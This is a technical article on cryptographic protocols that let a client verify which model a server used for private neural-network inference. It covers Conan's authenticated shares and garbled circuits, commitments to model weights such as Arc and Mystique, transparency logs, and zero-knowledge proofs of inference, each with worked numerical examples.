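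The client must not reveal the vector a until the server is bound to ν. If the server knew that a would be (2, 3), it could add 3 to the first output and subtract 2 from the second, and the errors would cancel. For the same reason, the client needs a new vector a for every query. The parties therefore have to compute aᵀW from all the weights each time, so the total work falls by much less than the number of products to check does.

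### The non-linear layer

The parties now hold shares of 38 and need shares of ReLU(38). Like DELPHI, Conan uses a garbled circuit for this, but with the roles swapped, so the client writes the circuit and the server evaluates it.

The party that writes the circuit decides what it computes, and the other party sees only encrypted tables. Chen and colleagues describe how a malicious server could use this to break privacy in DELPHI, a semi-honest protocol. The circuit is supposed to return the activation minus a random mask that the client chooses. For each bit of the mask, the client should receive one of two strings, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. A cheating server supplies the string for 0 in both cases, so the circuit subtracts nothing and the server learns the activation. The server can then compute the rest of the network in the clear, use zeros as the weights of the last layer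 and add the correct answer to its own share, so the client gets the right answer and notices nothing.

The party that evaluates the circuit has much less freedom, because it gets one string for each wire and cannot work out the string for the opposite bit. However, the server receives the strings for its own share by oblivious transfer, and in some semi-honest versions of that protocol a dishonest receiver can obtain both messages. Conan therefore uses a version that prevents this.

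The client writes a circuit that adds the two shares, 30 and 8, and applies ReLU. It sends the server the circuit and the strings for its own share, 30. The server obtains the strings for its share, 8, by oblivious transfer. It then evaluates the circuit and gets one string for each bit of the sum and each bit of the activation.

The parties then turn the strings back into shares. For each bit of the activation, the client picks a random number r and arranges that the string for 0 unlocks r and the string for 1 unlocks r + 1. The client keeps −r, so its number and the server's add up to the bit. Each party multiplies its number for each bit by the bit's place value (1, 2, 4 and so on) and adds up the results to get its share of the activation. Suppose the server gets 90 and the client gets 49. These add up to 139, which wraps to 38.

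The server's new share also needs a tag. The parties repeat the conversion with Δ in place of 1, so the string for 1 now unlocks r + Δ, and they end up with shares of Δ times the activation. The client has to use fresh random numbers, or the server could subtract one set of messages from the other and learn Δ − 1. In the example, 37·38 wraps to 93, which the parties might split into 60 for the server, which keeps it as the tag, and 33 for the client. The client calculates K = 37·49 − 33 = 1780, which wraps to 63. The tag is valid because 63 + 37·90 = 3393, which wraps to 60.

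The server could still have entered a share other than 8 into the circuit. To detect this, the parties use the same conversion to make a second tag for the server's share, this time from the strings for the sum, and compare it with the original tag from the linear layer. If the server entered 8, the two tags differ by the same amount as the client's two values of K. If it entered 9, the two differences are 37 apart, and the server would need to know Δ to hide the mismatch.

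Chen and colleagues adapted this design for Conan from SIMC, a protocol that guards against cheating clients. SIMC sends two encrypted messages for each bit it converts. In Conan, the client sends only one, because it derives r from one of the strings and a server holding that string can compute its number by itself.

Conan's other saving is in the sign test. Numbers above p/2 stand for negatives, and comparing a number with p/2 takes about as many gates as the number has bits. Conan checks only the top bit, which requires no additional gates. With p = 101, for example, numbers from 51 up are negative, but the top bit of a seven-bit number is 1 only from 64 up, so the two tests disagree from 51 to 63. The values inside a network are normally far too small to reach the equivalent range for a 44-bit prime.

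### One check for the whole query

All these checks have the form M = K + Δ·d, where the server knows M and d and the client knows K and Δ, so Conan postpones them and combines them into one. The client sends the server a random coefficient for each equation. The server multiplies each M and each d by the matching coefficient, sums the Ms and the ds separately, masks the two totals with a fresh authenticated random number and sends them back. The client does the same with its Ks and tests a single equation. If it fails, the client stops.

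| What the server does | Which equation fails |
|---|---|
| Multiplies the client's encrypted share by a changed weight | The tag on the linear layer's output |
| Multiplies its own share by a changed weight, or adds up incorrectly | The product check |
| Enters a different share into the garbled circuit | The comparison of the two tags |
| Alters its share of an activation after the circuit | The product check in the next layer |
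| Alters its share of the final result | The tag that the server sends with that share |

If the server has switched models since the commitment, it fails the first two tests in every layer where the weights differ. The client can tell from the combined check that at least one equation failed, but not which one.

Combining the equations creates another way to cheat undetected, because several errors might cancel out. Chen and colleagues put the probability that n incorrect equations pass at no more than (2 + n)/p. The 2 comes from the quadratic equation in the product check, and the n comes from a shortcut in which the client sends one random number χ and both parties use its powers χ, χ², χ³, … as coefficients. Errors e₁ to e_n then cancel if e₁χ + e₂χ² + … + e_nχⁿ = 0, and an equation of degree n can have up to n solutions.

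With a 44-bit prime, that bound is too weak for a real network. The larger of the two networks in the Conan experiments computes about 173,000 ReLUs per query. Each ReLU adds at least two equations, so n is at least 346,000, and the bound only guarantees that a cheating server succeeds with probability below about one in 25 million. Chen and colleagues aim for 40 bits of statistical security, or about one in 1.1 trillion. The bound guarantees that level only for at most 13 equations.

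Their full protocol avoids the problem by picking a separate random coefficient for each equation. Errors then cancel with probability 1/p however many equations there are, by the same argument as for the vector a. Yang and colleagues calculate that separate coefficients lower the soundness error of their own protocol from (t + 3)/p for t multiplications to 4/p. They generate the coefficients from a short random seed, which adds a negligible chance that the server guesses the seed.

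The same reasoning gives about 4/p for Conan: 2/p for the quadratic equation, 1/p for the coefficients and 1/p for the vector a. That is at most one in 2.2 trillion, which meets the target. Even without a seed, sending 346,000 coefficients of 44 bits each would take only about 2 MB.

### Measurements

Chen and colleagues ran the protocol on two small convolutional neural networks. The two-layer one classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the seven-layer one sorts small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories. The experiments used a single processor thread on Amazon cloud machines, with two simulated network connections. The fast connection (584 MB per second) had a round-trip delay of 21 milliseconds, and the slow one (44 MB per second) had a delay of 40 milliseconds.

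The table gives the cost of one query, without the one-off commitment and accuracy proof.

| | Linear layers | Non-linear layers | **Whole query** | *If split:* offline | *If split:* online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, data (MB) | 38.96 | 83.94 | **122.90** | 190.85 | 10.24 |
| MNIST, fast network (s) | 6.44 | 1.07 | **7.51** | 6.40 | 0.80 |
| MNIST, slow network (s) | 8.35 | 3.09 | **11.44** | 8.90 | 3.45 |
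| CIFAR-10, data (MB) | 107.83 | 1,402.27 | **1,510.10** | 2,790.03 | 235.52 |
| CIFAR-10, fast network (s) | 30.57 | 12.97 | **43.54** | 46.04 | 7.86 |
| CIFAR-10, slow network (s) | 35.44 | 40.27 | **75.71** | 90.47 | 25.21 |

Classifying one tiny photograph on the fast network takes 43.54 seconds and requires sending 1.5 GB of data. The linear layers take most of the time because of the encryption, while the non-linear layers account for 93% of the data. On the slow network, the non-linear layers take longer than the linear ones, since sending their 1,402 MB at 44 MB per second takes 32 seconds.

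Each ReLU takes about 8 KB of communication. The three conversions from strings to shares make up at most 0.7 KB of that, so nearly all the rest must come from the garbled circuit and the oblivious transfers. A smaller circuit would reduce this communication. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) puts only the sign test into the circuit and multiplies by the sign in a separate step. This made SIMC's circuit about two-thirds smaller and its non-linear layers at least 1.3 times more efficient. Conan computes the whole ReLU inside the circuit.

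The parties can do much of the computation before the client knows its input. The client picks its random share x_C in advance, and the parties use it for the encrypted half of the linear layer. They also prepare the garbled circuits. Once the client has its input x, it sends the server the other share, x − x_C. The wait for a CIFAR-10 answer then falls from 43.54 to 7.86 seconds on the fast network and from 75.71 to 25.21 seconds on the slow one. But the total amount of data doubles to about 3 GB, and the parties need new garbled circuits for every query. Preparing in advance suits a hospital that can do it overnight for a known number of scans, but it helps little if a service is busy all day.

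Chen and colleagues compare Conan with Overdrive, a general-purpose protocol from the SPDZ family. On the fast network, Conan was 16.54 times faster and sent 72 times less data for MNIST, and was 67.36 times faster and sent 164 times less data for CIFAR-10. These ratios imply that Overdrive takes about 49 minutes and sends about 247 GB to classify one CIFAR-10 image.

Chen and colleagues did not run Overdrive themselves but took its figures from a graph in the paper on Muse, a protocol that protects a semi-honest server from malicious clients. Those runs used eight threads, which should favour Overdrive, but Overdrive also solves a harder problem because it protects each party against the other. In the slides for the Muse talk (Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2021, *MUSE*), which use the same CIFAR-10 network, Muse was about 21 times faster than Overdrive in the preparation phase and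 about 8.6 times faster when answering. Muse, like Conan, assumes that one party is semi-honest, so a good part of Conan's lead probably comes from that assumption.

### Limits

The assumption protects the client but leaves the server exposed. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that a malicious client can extract the weights from many semi-honest protocols with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that only studies a model's answers. Before each ReLU, the client adds a large number to its share so that the total is positive and passes through unchanged, then subtracts the number afterwards. Without working ReLUs, the network is a system of linear equations that the client can solve for the exact weights.

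Conan has no tags on the client's shares, so the same attack should work there. The client also writes the garbled circuits and could leave out the ReLU. A company worried about clients copying its model would therefore have to limit Conan to clients it trusts, or accept the overhead of a protocol that protects both sides.

Much of the research on this problem instead assumes that the server can be trusted and the clients cannot. Xu and colleagues, for example, find it reasonable to trust a server that a reputable organisation maintains, but not thousands of unknown clients. That may be right for a large public service, but the audits of commercial endpoints and resellers suggest that it is less safe to rely on the reputation of whoever is serving a model.

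The non-linear step also limits how much engineers can speed up Conan. *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) found that SIMC's method of turning strings into shares can leak a ReLU's inputs and outputs if the parties reuse a garbled circuit for several inputs, and used those leaked values to recover one layer's weights almost exactly. Conan builds on the same method with the roles reversed, so a similar leak would expose the client's data to the server. Single-use circuits, the usual kind, do not have this problem.

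When a check fails, the client has no answer. Because it is a designated verifier, it also has no evidence that would convince anyone else. It cannot tell a deliberate swap from a bug in the server's software. A hospital that needs a diagnosis the same day would have to keep a second provider ready.

Chen and colleagues did not test transformers, the type of network behind language models. They argue that Conan could run them, since a garbled circuit can compute any function. But transformers need operations such as exponentiation, division and reciprocal square roots, which take between 3,000 and 11,000 multiplication gates each. ReLU is far simpler, and it already accounts for most of the data in Conan's larger test.

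## Linking the protocol to a public commitment

With authenticated weights alone, a company could still give a regulator one model and the hospital another, and neither could tell from its tags. To prevent this, the server publishes one short commitment for everybody and proves to each client that the authenticated weights match the commitment. The client needs this proof only once, before its first query, because the tags then bind the server to those weights. Comparing the weights with the commitment is hard without revealing the weights or taking days.

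### Computing on committed inputs

Cryptographers worked on this problem long before private inference made it pressing. *Efficient Two-Party Secure Computation on Committed Inputs* (Jarecki and Shmatikov, 2007) presents a protocol in which two parties commit to their inputs and then prove that they are using the committed values. One aim is to keep a party's inputs consistent across several computations in a larger protocol. The paper also describes an attack on oblivious transfer without commitments. If the connection fails and the parties start again, a cheating receiver can ask for one message the first time and the other the second time, and so get both.

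Jarecki and Shmatikov's protocol is a version of garbled circuits in which the party that writes the circuit commits to the strings for every wire and proves that it encrypted each gate correctly. This makes it slow. An ordinary garbled circuit needs a few fast symmetric encryptions per gate, while this one needs exponentiations with numbers about 2,048 bits long, even at the modest security level they use as an example.

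*Efficient Verification of Input Consistency in Server-Assisted Secure Function Evaluation* (2012) presents more efficient schemes for checking that two malicious parties use the same inputs in several runs, with the help of a third, semi-honest party. Some of the schemes work even if one of the two malicious parties did not take part in the earlier run. A second hospital that wants the model the first one received is in a similar position.

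*MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues, 2021) describes related work by Katz, Malozemoff and Wang on input validity, in which the parties compute on an input only after checking that it meets some condition. The condition could be that the input matches a published commitment. Two other groups, led by Kilbertus and Segal, applied this idea to machine learning. A regulator inspects a model and signs a hash of it, and clients later check inside the protocol that the server's model matches that hash.

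A company might have a reason to switch models after passing such an inspection. Agrawal and colleagues point out that requirements such as fairness and safety tend to lower a model's accuracy. In their test, changing a single parameter of a fair model made it more accurate but unfair.

### Hashing the weights inside the protocol

The most direct method is for the server to publish an ordinary hash commitment, c = H(W, r). The parties then recompute the hash inside the protocol from the weights the server entered, and reveal only whether the result equals c. The commitment is just 32 bytes, but hashing the weights inside the protocol requires an enormous amount of computation.

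Protocols that work on bits can usually process XOR gates with almost no work but have to do cryptographic work for every AND gate. Agrawal and colleagues count about 35 AND gates per bit of input for the standard hash function SHA-3. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so hashing it takes about 3.9 trillion AND gates. A garbled circuit typically needs 32 bytes per AND gate, so one party would have to send the other about 125 TB.

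Some hash functions are designed to use fewer AND gates. LowMCHash-256 needs about 14 per bit, but Agrawal and colleagues describe it as new and susceptible to attack. They reduce the number to about half a gate per bit by using an index that the client secretly picks. The protocol expands the index into a long string of random-looking bits. The parties split the weights into blocks of 1,024 bits and XOR each block with this string. They then combine the bits in pairs with AND gates and keep only the parity of the results. This shrinks each block to a single bit, so an ordinary hash of what remains needs few AND gates. If the server has changed a block, the block's parity bit differs for about half of the possible indices, and the server does not know which index the client picked.

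The published commitment has to include the correct hash for every index. With the paper's parameters, there are 34,080 hashes, which take up about 1 MB. The check ran 60 times faster than one with SHA-3 and used 36 times less communication, but a cheating server escapes detection with a probability of up to 5/8. Cryptographers call this covert security. It suits companies that would suffer badly from being caught even occasionally, especially since the client can show others evidence of the cheating.

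For a hospital that relies on individual diagnoses, a probability of 5/8 is far too high. Repeating the check 59 times would reduce it to below one in 1.1 trillion, but at half a gate per bit each, 59 repetitions take about 30 gates per bit, nearly as many as SHA-3 needs. Agrawal and colleagues also describe a more efficient way to strengthen the check, but say it does not yet beat specialised hash functions on inputs of practical size. Preparing the commitment is also slow, because the server has to process the whole model once per index. Agrawal and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes for a million bits. At that rate, the 7-billion-weight model would take about three years, although a company could divide the work among many machines.

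### Hashing an encrypted copy

The client contributes no data to the hash, so the parties do not have to compute it jointly. The server can compute it alone and prove in zero knowledge that it did so correctly. The QuickSilver method, which Conan uses for its product check, takes about one bit of communication per AND gate, so a proof for SHA-3 would need about 490 GB instead of 125 TB.

Weng, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Mystique*, a system for zero-knowledge proofs about neural networks, avoid most of this by hashing an encrypted copy of the model. The procedure, which Weng (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Efficient and Scalable Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, sets out in detail, runs as follows:

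1. The server picks a secret key k and encrypts each block of weights xᵢ as cᵢ = xᵢ + F(k, i). F is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.
2. The server builds a Merkle tree over the encrypted blocks. It hashes every block, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left.
3. The server publishes the root and a hash of k together with a random string. These take up 64 bytes in total.
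4. When a client signs up, the server sends it the encrypted blocks. The client hashes them on its own computer and compares the result with the published root.
5. The server authenticates k and the random string and proves in zero knowledge that they match the published hash.
6. The parties compute F(k, i) from the authenticated key and subtract it from cᵢ. This leaves them with authenticated weights.

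The client can hash the encrypted blocks in the open because they reveal nothing without k. The server cannot substitute other weights at step 6, since a given key and encrypted block determine exactly one value of xᵢ. The proof has to cover F for every block, but F can be much simpler than a hash function. Mystique uses LowMC, a cipher with few AND gates. Weng reports that this takes 55 microseconds per 64-bit block, compared with 395 for a commitment made with SHA-256, and needs less than a tenth of the communication.

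On two Amazon cloud machines, the conversion took 1.7 seconds for LeNet-5, an image classifier with 62,000 parameters. It took 646 seconds for ResNet-50 (23.5 million parameters) and 1,169 seconds for ResNet-101 (42.5 million). The conversion processed about 144 KB of weights per second, so a 14 GB language model would take about 27 hours. Weng also chose LowMC's settings for at most 8 GB of data per key, so the server would need two keys for that model.

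LowMC works on bits, while Conan needs numbers modulo a prime. Mystique can convert between them, but each conversion takes at least 33 microseconds, which adds about 64 hours for 7 billion weights. The server would have to repeat the setup, which takes almost four days, for every client and every new version of the model. A hospital might accept a setup that long if it happened only once.

### One commitment for every weight

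Both methods so far require a complicated calculation on all the weights. With a homomorphic commitment, the parties can first combine the weights into a single number and do the complicated part only once.

Pedersen commitments are the usual example. A commitment to x has the form gˣ·hʳ, where g and h are public elements of a mathematical group and r is random. Multiplying a commitment to 5 by a commitment to 7 gives g¹²·hʳ for a new r, which is a commitment to 12. Anyone can do this without knowing either number.

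*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cerebro, a platform for joint machine learning, uses this property. The data owner publishes a separate commitment to each value. To check them, the parties pick a random number β and add up the values inside the protocol, multiplying the first by 1, the second by β, the third by β² and so on. They do the same with the random numbers r. These sums add very little overhead on secret shares. Still inside the protocol, the parties compute one Pedersen commitment from the two totals, then reveal it. Outside the protocol, each verifier combines the published commitments using the same powers of β and checks that the result matches the revealed commitment.

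For large models, this takes much less computation than hashing, but the published commitment is no longer short. Each Pedersen commitment takes at least 32 bytes, so 7 billion of them take up 224 GB, 16 times as much as the weights. The client also has to perform a slow group operation for every weight.

### Evaluating the weights as a polynomial

Lycklama and colleagues keep the random combination but make the commitment short. Their system, Arc, ties together the training, use and later auditing of a private model, so that a client who doubts a prediction can demand an audit of the same model and data that produced it. To compare the model in the protocol with the published one, Arc treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial:

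g(z) = w₁z + w₂z² + … + w_d·z^d.

The model's owner publishes a polynomial commitment, a short value that fixes g. The owner can later prove what g equals at any chosen point without revealing the coefficients. The check has four steps:

1. The server picks a random mask ω, enters it into the protocol and sends the client a commitment to it.
2. The parties pick a random point β.
3. They compute ρ = ω + g(β) from the weights in the protocol and reveal the result.
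4. The server proves that the committed polynomial plus the committed mask also equals ρ at β.

Arc was designed for secret shares, but the check should work just as well on Conan's authenticated weights, because step 3 only adds values and multiplies them by public numbers. Take the weights 5 and 7 from the earlier examples, with tags 3 and 16, client K values 20 and 60, and Δ = 37. The polynomial is g(z) = 5z + 7z². Let β = 3, and let the mask ω = 40 have tag 10 and K = 45.

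The server computes 5·3 + 7·9 + 40 = 118, which wraps to 17. It combines the tags in the same way and gets 3·3 + 16·9 + 10 = 163, which wraps to 62. The client computes 20·3 + 60·9 + 45 = 645, which wraps to 39. When the server reveals 17 and 62, the client checks that 39 + 37·17 = 668 wraps to 62, so it knows that 17 is the correct value for the authenticated weights. The server then has to prove that the published polynomial also gives 17. The client cannot work out g(3) from 17 because it does not know ω.

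Arc uses KZG commitments, named after their inventors Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. They depend on a number α that nobody is supposed to know. A setup procedure encodes α, α², α³ and so on as points on an elliptic curve and publishes the points. People can add these points and multiply them by known numbers, but they cannot recover α. The commitment to g is a single point that encodes g(α) in the same way.

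To prove that g(β) = v, the server divides g(z) − v by z − β, which leaves no remainder exactly when the claim is true. The server sends the quotient's value at α, again as a single point. The client verifies the division with a pairing, an operation that can multiply two disguised numbers once. The client's work on this proof does not depend on the number of weights.

The setup is the weak point because anyone who learns α can make a commitment match any model, although the weights stay hidden. Lycklama and colleagues suggest that several parties generate α jointly, or that the auditor generates and then deletes it. The server must also store one published point per weight. On Arc's curve, a point takes about 48 bytes, so 7 billion weights require about 336 GB. The client does not need these points.

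### The chance that a wrong model passes

Suppose the server had published a commitment to the weights 5 and 7 but authenticated 2 and 8. At β = 3, the authenticated weights give 2·3 + 8·9 = 78 and the committed weights give 5·3 + 7·9 = 78, so the server would pass the check. The two polynomials differ by 3z − z², which is zero only when z is 0 or 3, so the server passes for two of the 101 possible values of β. The server must not learn β until it has authenticated the weights, because otherwise it could choose wrong weights that pass.

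With d weights, the difference between the two polynomials can be zero at up to d points. Lycklama and colleagues therefore bound the chance that a wrong model passes by d/p, where p is the prime at which numbers wrap around. For 7 billion weights and a 44-bit prime,

7,000,000,000 / 2⁴⁴ ≈ 1/2,500 ≈ 2⁻¹¹.

This is the worst case. Two unrelated models would typically agree at only about one point, but a server that chooses its weights carefully can increase that number, and the client cannot rule that out. Checking four independent random points, with a new mask for each, would lower the bound to about 2⁻⁴⁵.

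A polynomial with more variables also solves the problem. Four weights fit into a polynomial with two variables:

w₁ + w₂a + w₃b + w₄ab.

Each additional variable doubles the number of terms, so 33 variables provide about 8.6 billion terms, enough for 7 billion weights. The polynomial is multilinear, which means that no term contains the same variable twice. Its degree is therefore at most 33 instead of 7 billion, and the bound becomes

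33 / 2⁴⁴ ≈ 2⁻³⁹.

That is about one in 530 billion, just short of the one in 1.1 trillion that Chen and colleagues aim for in Conan.

### Small protocol fields and large curve fields

These calculations assume that the protocol and the commitment wrap around at the same 44-bit prime, which KZG does not allow. KZG's numbers have to wrap around at the size of its group of curve points, and a group with only 2⁴⁴ elements would be insecure because an attacker could find α in a few million steps. Arc uses the curve BLS12-377, whose group size is a 253-bit prime. With a prime this large, the chance of a wrong model passing is negligible even with one variable and one random point.

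The parties could run the whole neural network on 253-bit numbers, but every number would be almost six times as long as in Conan. Lycklama and colleagues instead run the network on short numbers and convert the weights to 253-bit numbers for the check. The parties cannot reuse their old shares in the larger range. For example, 81 and 56 are shares of 37 if numbers wrap at 100, but they add up to 137 if numbers wrap at 1,000. The parties have to break each weight into bits and reassemble the bits in the larger range, without revealing them. In Arc's inference experiments, this conversion accounted for 35% to 66% of the time that the consistency layer added.

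Some polynomial commitments use hashes and error-correcting codes instead of elliptic curves. Brakedown, for example, works with any sufficiently large prime, so a protocol using it could avoid the conversion, and the 44-bit calculations above would apply. But its proofs are much longer than KZG's. Its commitments also cannot be added together, so Arc's masking step would need a different design.

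### Arc's measurements

Lycklama and colleagues built Arc on MP-SPDZ and compared three ways of checking consistency: their own polynomial method, SHA-3 inside the protocol, and Cerebro's Pedersen commitments. They ran the computation with three parties, which allows faster protocols than two parties can use. They tested semi-honest and malicious protocols on a fast local network and on a simulated long-distance network with an 80-millisecond round-trip delay.

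The table shows how much time each method added to training under malicious security on the fast network. The added time covers both checking the training data and committing to the finished model. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated many of the longer times from shorter runs.

| Model and dataset | Parameters | Training alone | Arc | SHA-3 | Pedersen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Adult (incomes) | 3,000 | 14.7 minutes | 14.4 seconds | 16.8 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
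| LeNet, MNIST | 431,000 | 14.6 hours | 3.9 minutes | 5.6 hours | 22.6 hours |
| AlexNet variant, CIFAR-10 | 3.9 million | 5.3 days | 13.3 minutes | 19.1 hours | 1.3 weeks |
| BERT, QNLI (question answering) | 85 million | 4.2 weeks | 28.9 minutes | 2.9 days | 38.2 weeks |

The paper's main claim is that Arc is up to 10⁴ times faster and 10⁶ times more concise than the alternatives. The speed figure roughly matches the largest gap between Arc and SHA-3, which occurred for CIFAR-10 on the slow network with a semi-honest protocol. Arc added 8.7 minutes in that setting, while SHA-3 added 7.5 weeks, about 8,800 times as long. The gap with Pedersen commitments was even larger.

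The claim that Arc's receipts are smaller holds only against Pedersen commitments. A client using Arc stores a 720-byte receipt for each prediction, while the Pedersen version takes 5 GB for CIFAR-10 and 11 GB for BERT because it includes a separate commitment for every weight and every item of training data. With SHA-3, the receipt is 608 bytes, slightly smaller than Arc's.

The results are worse for inference. Even with Arc's method, the consistency operations took from a few seconds for the smaller models to a few minutes for BERT, at least ten times as long as the inference itself. SHA-3 needed more than 30 hours for a single CIFAR-10 prediction on the slow network. The parties can avoid repeating most of this work by keeping the converted shares of the model after the first check. In a protocol with authenticated weights, one check per client is enough.

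If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, checking a model with 7 billion weights would take several hours. This is shorter than the days Mystique's conversion would need, but Arc's times were measured with three parties on a fast network, and with much larger machines for BERT. Lycklama and colleagues expect two-party protocols to increase the overhead of all three methods, and of SHA-3 and Pedersen commitments most of all. Mystique also has the advantage of needing no secret α.

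### Making sure everyone sees the same commitment

A public commitment is of little use if the server can show each client a different one. Weng assumes that the server publishes the commitment on a "bulletin board", such as a well-established website or a blockchain. The company's own website would not be enough, because a web server can send different pages to different visitors.

Suppose the company gives the hospital a digitally signed statement that version 3 of its model has the commitment c. If the regulator holds a signed statement with a different commitment for version 3, the two together prove that the company gave conflicting answers, although somebody has to compare them first. Anyone, including a court, can check the signatures, which is not true of the authentication tags.

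An append-only log makes the comparison routine. Web browsers already rely on such logs to detect fraudulent website certificates, in a system called Certificate Transparency. The log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and signs the root. The operator can prove that an entry is in the tree by supplying a few hashes, about 20 for a log with a million entries. It can also prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. Anyone who has kept an old root will therefore notice if the operator deletes or edits an entry.

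A dishonest operator could still maintain two logs and show one to regulators and the other to hospitals. To prevent this, clients need to compare roots with each other, or rely on independent witnesses who sign a root only if it extends the last one they saw. A root is only 32 bytes, so these checks are easy to do regularly.

An entry for a model would contain its name, version, architecture, number format and commitment. A company can log any number of models, and an honest one might well log both a full-size model and a 4-bit copy. If it logs two commitments under the same name and version, everyone can see the conflict. The hospital still has to check that the commitment in its own proof is the one listed under the name it is paying for. In Arc, the client starts each request by naming the commitment of the model it wants, and the computing parties stop if the model's owner supplies a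 different model.

### Announcing an update

Companies often have good reasons to change a model, and a commitment should not prevent that. To release a new version, the server adds a new entry to the log and leaves the old one in place. It then authenticates the new weights with each client and proves that they match the new entry.

Because the server cannot switch models unnoticed, clients have some control over when they change versions. A hospital that has tested version 3 on its own patients may want to test version 4 before switching, and the server can run both in the meantime. The server could also give a new client an outdated model whose commitment is still in the log, so the client should check that it is getting the latest version or the one named in its contract.

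Like the random numbers behind the tags, the key k in Mystique must be new for every version of the model. If the server reused k, any client with encrypted copies of two versions could see how each weight had changed.

Frequent updates take a lot of computation because the server has to repeat the authentication and the proof with every client. With 1,000 clients and a proof that takes several hours, weekly releases would require thousands of hours of computation each week. A company might reasonably group small changes into fewer releases. Competitors can also see from the log how often the company changes its model, but not what changed.

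## Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

The tags in Conan convince only the client that holds the key, and every client needs its own authenticated copy of the weights. With a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the server publishes one commitment, and anyone who has it can check the proof that comes with an answer. However, the server normally has to see the question.

### What the server proves

The server proves that it knows weights W and a random value r that match the published commitment c and give the answer y on the input x:

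c = H(W, r) and y = f(W, x).

The server must prove that it knows suitable weights, because a proof that they exist would be almost useless. A hash compresses billions of weights into 256 bits, so other weights with the same hash are bound to exist, although nobody can find them. Cryptographers therefore use proofs of knowledge, which only a server that has such weights can produce. Input substitution is no longer a problem, because c is part of the statement. A server that answered with a model that needs less compute would still have to run the committed model to produce the proof, and the two answers would differ.

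The statement to be proved is longer for language models. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually pick at random among the likely ones, so a server that chose its own random numbers could keep trying until it got an answer it liked. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) includes the sampling rule in the statement and derives the random numbers from a number the client supplies. The statement also says when a reply has to end, because otherwise a valid reply would still be valid if the server cut it short. A server can still refuse to answer until the client sends a number that produces an answer it likes, so *Sable* advises clients to count refusals.

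Proving this statement does not hide x from the server. The system in *NanoZK* (2026), which proves each layer of a language model separately, can hide the prompt from whoever checks the proof but not from the provider, so such a proof alone would not be enough for the hospital.

Seeing the input also makes the server's job much easier. It can run the model at normal speed, send the answer and generate the proof afterwards, without exchanging messages with the client. The proof can cover a whole reply in one pass through the model, because the server already has the full text and the model's choice at each position depends only on the text before it.

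### Reducing a matrix product to one number

Proof systems for neural networks mostly handle linear layers with the sumcheck protocol, which replaces a long calculation with a claim about a single number. For example, a layer might have two outputs, the first using the weights 5 and 7 from the earlier examples and the second using 6 and 9. With the inputs 2 and 4, the outputs are 38 and 48. Numbers again wrap around at 101.

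The client picks a random number, r = 3, and combines the two outputs with the coefficients 1 − r = −2 and r = 3:

−2·38 + 3·48 = 68.

The same combination of the two rows of weights gives −2·5 + 3·6 = 8 and −2·7 + 3·9 = 13. If the outputs are correct, then 8·2 + 13·4 must also equal 68, which it does. Conan's product check combines rows in a similar way, but the client there has keys for the weights. Here the client has only the commitment, so it cannot compute 8 and 13.

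The server therefore draws a line through each pair of numbers. The line a(z) = 8 + 5z is 8 at z = 0 and 13 at z = 1, and the line b(z) = 2 + 2z does the same for the inputs, 2 and 4. Their product is

g(z) = a(z)·b(z) = 16 + 26z + 10z².

The two terms of the sum are g(0) = 16 and g(1) = 52. The server sends the coefficients 16, 26 and 10, and the client checks that g(0) + g(1) = 68. The client then picks another random number, s = 4, and calculates g(4) = 280, which wraps to 78. It knows the inputs, so it calculates b(4) = 10 itself. The server claims that a(4) = 28, and the client checks that 28·10 also wraps to 78.

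All that remains is to check the number 28, which depends on all four weights:

6·5 − 8·7 − 9·6 + 12·9 = 28.

The client knows the coefficients, since they come from r and s, but it needs the commitment to verify the total.

Suppose the server had falsely claimed that the first output was 39. The combined output would be 66, so the true polynomial g would fail the first check, because its values at z = 0 and z = 1 add up to 68. The server could instead send 15 + 26z + 10z², whose values at those points do add up to 66. At z = 4 this polynomial gives 279, which wraps to 77. To match it, the server would have to make a false claim about the committed weights, that a(4) is 38, because 38·10 wraps to 77.

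A cheating server goes undetected only if the client picks an unlucky value of r or s. A wrong pair of outputs gives the right combination for at most one value of r, and two different quadratic polynomials agree for at most two values of s.

With more inputs, the protocol repeats the second step, and each round halves the number of terms. A layer with 4,096 inputs takes 12 rounds. The server does little extra work, because that work grows with the number of entries in the matrices, not the number of multiplications. Two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices have 34 million entries in total, but multiplying them takes about 69 billion multiplications.

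In a deeper network, the client knows the inputs to the first layer but not to the later ones. The check on a later layer therefore ends with a claim about its inputs as well as one about its weights. Those inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the server proves the claim about them with another round of checks on that layer. The proof works backwards like this from the model's output to the client's input.

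### Lookup tables for non-linear steps

Sumcheck works well for sums and products but not for comparisons or exponentials. A server that knows all the values can handle these with a table instead of the large circuits that private inference needs. It commits to the input and output of every non-linear step, then proves that each pair appears in a public table of correct pairs. For ReLU, the table contains (38, 38) and (−14, 0), but not (−14, 5).

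For attention, the step in which a transformer weighs earlier tokens, Sable has the server subtract each token's score from the highest score and look up the exponential of the result, rounded to a whole number between 0 and 1,024. Sable's main table has 2²⁶ rows, or about 67 million. It also contains ranges of whole numbers, which the server uses to prove that it rounded correctly.

To prove that all its pairs are in the table, the server first turns each pair into a single number with the help of a random coefficient. Suppose the table then contains 10, 20 and 30, and the server has looked up 20, 30 and 20. It commits to how often it used each row: 0, 2 and 1 times. The client picks a random Z, and the server proves that

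1/(Z − 20) + 1/(Z − 30) + 1/(Z − 20) = 0/(Z − 10) + 2/(Z − 20) + 1/(Z − 30).

If the server had looked up 25, which is not in the table, the left side would contain the term 1/(Z − 25). No choice of counts on the right could produce it, so the two sides would differ for nearly every Z. This method is called LogUp.

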